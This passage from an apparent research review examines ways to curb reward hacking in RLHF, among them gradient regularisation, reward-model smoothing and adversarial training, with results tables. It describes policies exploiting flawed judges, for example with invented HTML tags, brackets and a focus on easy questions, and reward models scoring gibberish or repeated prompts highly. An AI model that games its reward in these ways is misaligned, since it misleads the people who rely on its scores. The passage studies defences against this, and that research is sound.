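The main experiments replaced the KL penalty with gradient regularisation. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later judged the trained policies against reference answers. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reward combined points for formatting with points for a correct answer. Either an exact rule or a small language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct, checked the answer, and the model did so by comparing it with the correct solution. The table shows win rates for AlpacaFarm and the percentage of correct test answers for GSM8K, all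 for Qwen2.5 policies.

| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, exact rule, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, exact rule, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

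On AlpacaFarm, the researchers tuned the strength of both penalties. They also repeated the whole process, including reward model training, twice more for the 1.5B policy. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate of the three reward models, however, reference resets scored 42.4 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for gradient regularisation.

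This test provides limited evidence about reward hacking. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so a policy that exploits its quirks would count as better. The researchers also stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training, so the figures do not show how badly each method would fail if training continued.

The last row of the table shows the clearest case of hacking. The 1.5B policy answered 37.5 percent of the problems correctly before training and 1.9 percent after training without a penalty against the judge. In the runs with the 0.5B policy, the answers filled with brackets and invented HTML tags that the judge wrongly rewarded, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. Gradient regularisation prevented this collapse, but the 0.5B policy ended 15 points below the one trained with the exact rule, so errors in the judge still hurt performance.

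The comparison with the KL penalty provides weaker evidence in maths than on AlpacaFarm. Ackermann and colleagues reused the strengths of both penalties from the earlier experiments without tuning them. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without a penalty, but report no such search for the KL penalty. A different weight might have improved the KL penalty's results, especially for the 0.5B policy with the exact rule, where it performed worse than no penalty.

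On MATH, a harder set of problems scored by an exact rule, gradient regularisation raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct to 57.6 percent, from 54.8 percent with no penalty. No run used a KL penalty. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as the policy hacking the reward by concentrating on easy questions. But accuracy also fell on the second-easiest fifth, from 76.2 to 73.9 percent, so ordinary instability late in training could explain much of the pattern.

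### Making the reward model less sensitive

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider changes to the reward model's weights instead of the policy's. The training algorithm draws several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If an answer's lead over the average has the wrong sign, training reinforces a bad answer. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse that sign:

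|lead| / (distance of the answer's features from the group's average)

The features are the numbers that enter the last layer. If two answers both lead by 0.5 but their features are 2 and 10 away from the average, changing the layer's weights by 0.25 and 0.05 respectively is enough to erase those leads. The method then shrinks each lead to the smallest value that a weight change of a chosen size could produce. For a change of 0.04, the first answer keeps 84 percent of its lead and the second only 20 percent. The method had the best win rate in most tests on summaries and AlpacaFarm. It gives less influence to unusual answers with small leads, but, like gradient regularisation, it does not make the reward model smoother over texts.

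There is little evidence on whether smoothing a reward model's response to its input reduces reward hacking, but reward models clearly need more stable scores. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, and leading reward models often reversed their preferences. On maths problems, swapping the format of the final answers lowered one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

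Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with the additional loss

α(R̂(x, y) − R̂(x, ỹ))²

where x is the prompt, y an answer and ỹ an automatic paraphrase of it. This penalises differences only between texts that should have the same score, so it does not force "with" and "without" together. On ordinary chat, the altered texts lowered the accuracy of a standard model by 15.3 points and that of the smoothed model by 7.9. On safety questions, the loss shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but the smoothed model was less accurate than the standard one both before the changes (78.9 against 84.6 percent) and after them (73.1 against 75.3).

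The smoothed model also selected better answers. A judge preferred its results in up to 59 percent of cases when each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, or when such picks were used for further training. Choosing among 64 answers optimises against a reward model much less strongly than thousands of training updates do, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how true quality changes during reinforcement learning.

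*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found the same weakness in reward models that score robots from images and a written goal. Paraphrasing the goal changed the scores these models gave to the same robot run. The more stable models chose runs with more real progress, but the comparison is between existing models that may also differ in other ways.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of smoothing on one reward model. They edited a rejected answer step by step until it scored higher than the preferred one. The table gives the average number of edits this took, so a higher number means a more robust model. Failed attacks count as 512 edits.

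| Training method | Random character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98 | 94 | 49 |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 |
| Changes to embeddings | 148 | 123 | 66 |
| Random character and word edits | 256 | 176 | 71 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 |
| Combined | 276 | 272 | 83 |

Smoothing over embeddings is the closest of these to a gradient penalty. It trains the model on small changes to the embeddings, chosen to maximise its loss. This helped only modestly against edits to real words, where 89 to 98 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Training on actual edits worked much better against similar edits. The combined method uses embeddings, both kinds of edits and inserted sentences, but leaves out paraphrases because they helped little.

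Tamber and colleagues also used the combined reward models for RLHF. At the same KL weight, the policies drifted less from their starting point than those trained against a standard reward model. A judge preferred answers from an 8B policy trained against the medium-strength version in 46.1 percent of comparisons and answers from the standard policy in 39.9 percent, with the rest tied. With a weaker KL penalty, the gap was 3.7 points. These results suggest a small benefit, but the experiments did not isolate the effect of embedding smoothing from the effects of the other methods or measure true quality throughout training.

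Small edits may also miss the failures that matter most. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that a reward model scores above average but a gold model places in roughly the bottom 5 percent. Replacing words with synonyms produced no such answers on 128 prompts, while a language model trained to find them succeeded on every test prompt. It found that widely used reward models gave high scores to answers without punctuation, answers that just repeat the prompt, and long answers with gibberish in the middle.

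Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples in each of two rounds. This let RLHF run for up to three times as many steps without reward hacking, but took about three times as much compute. Unlike smoothing, which spreads existing scores to nearby texts, this method adds training points in the distant regions that a policy would otherwise exploit.
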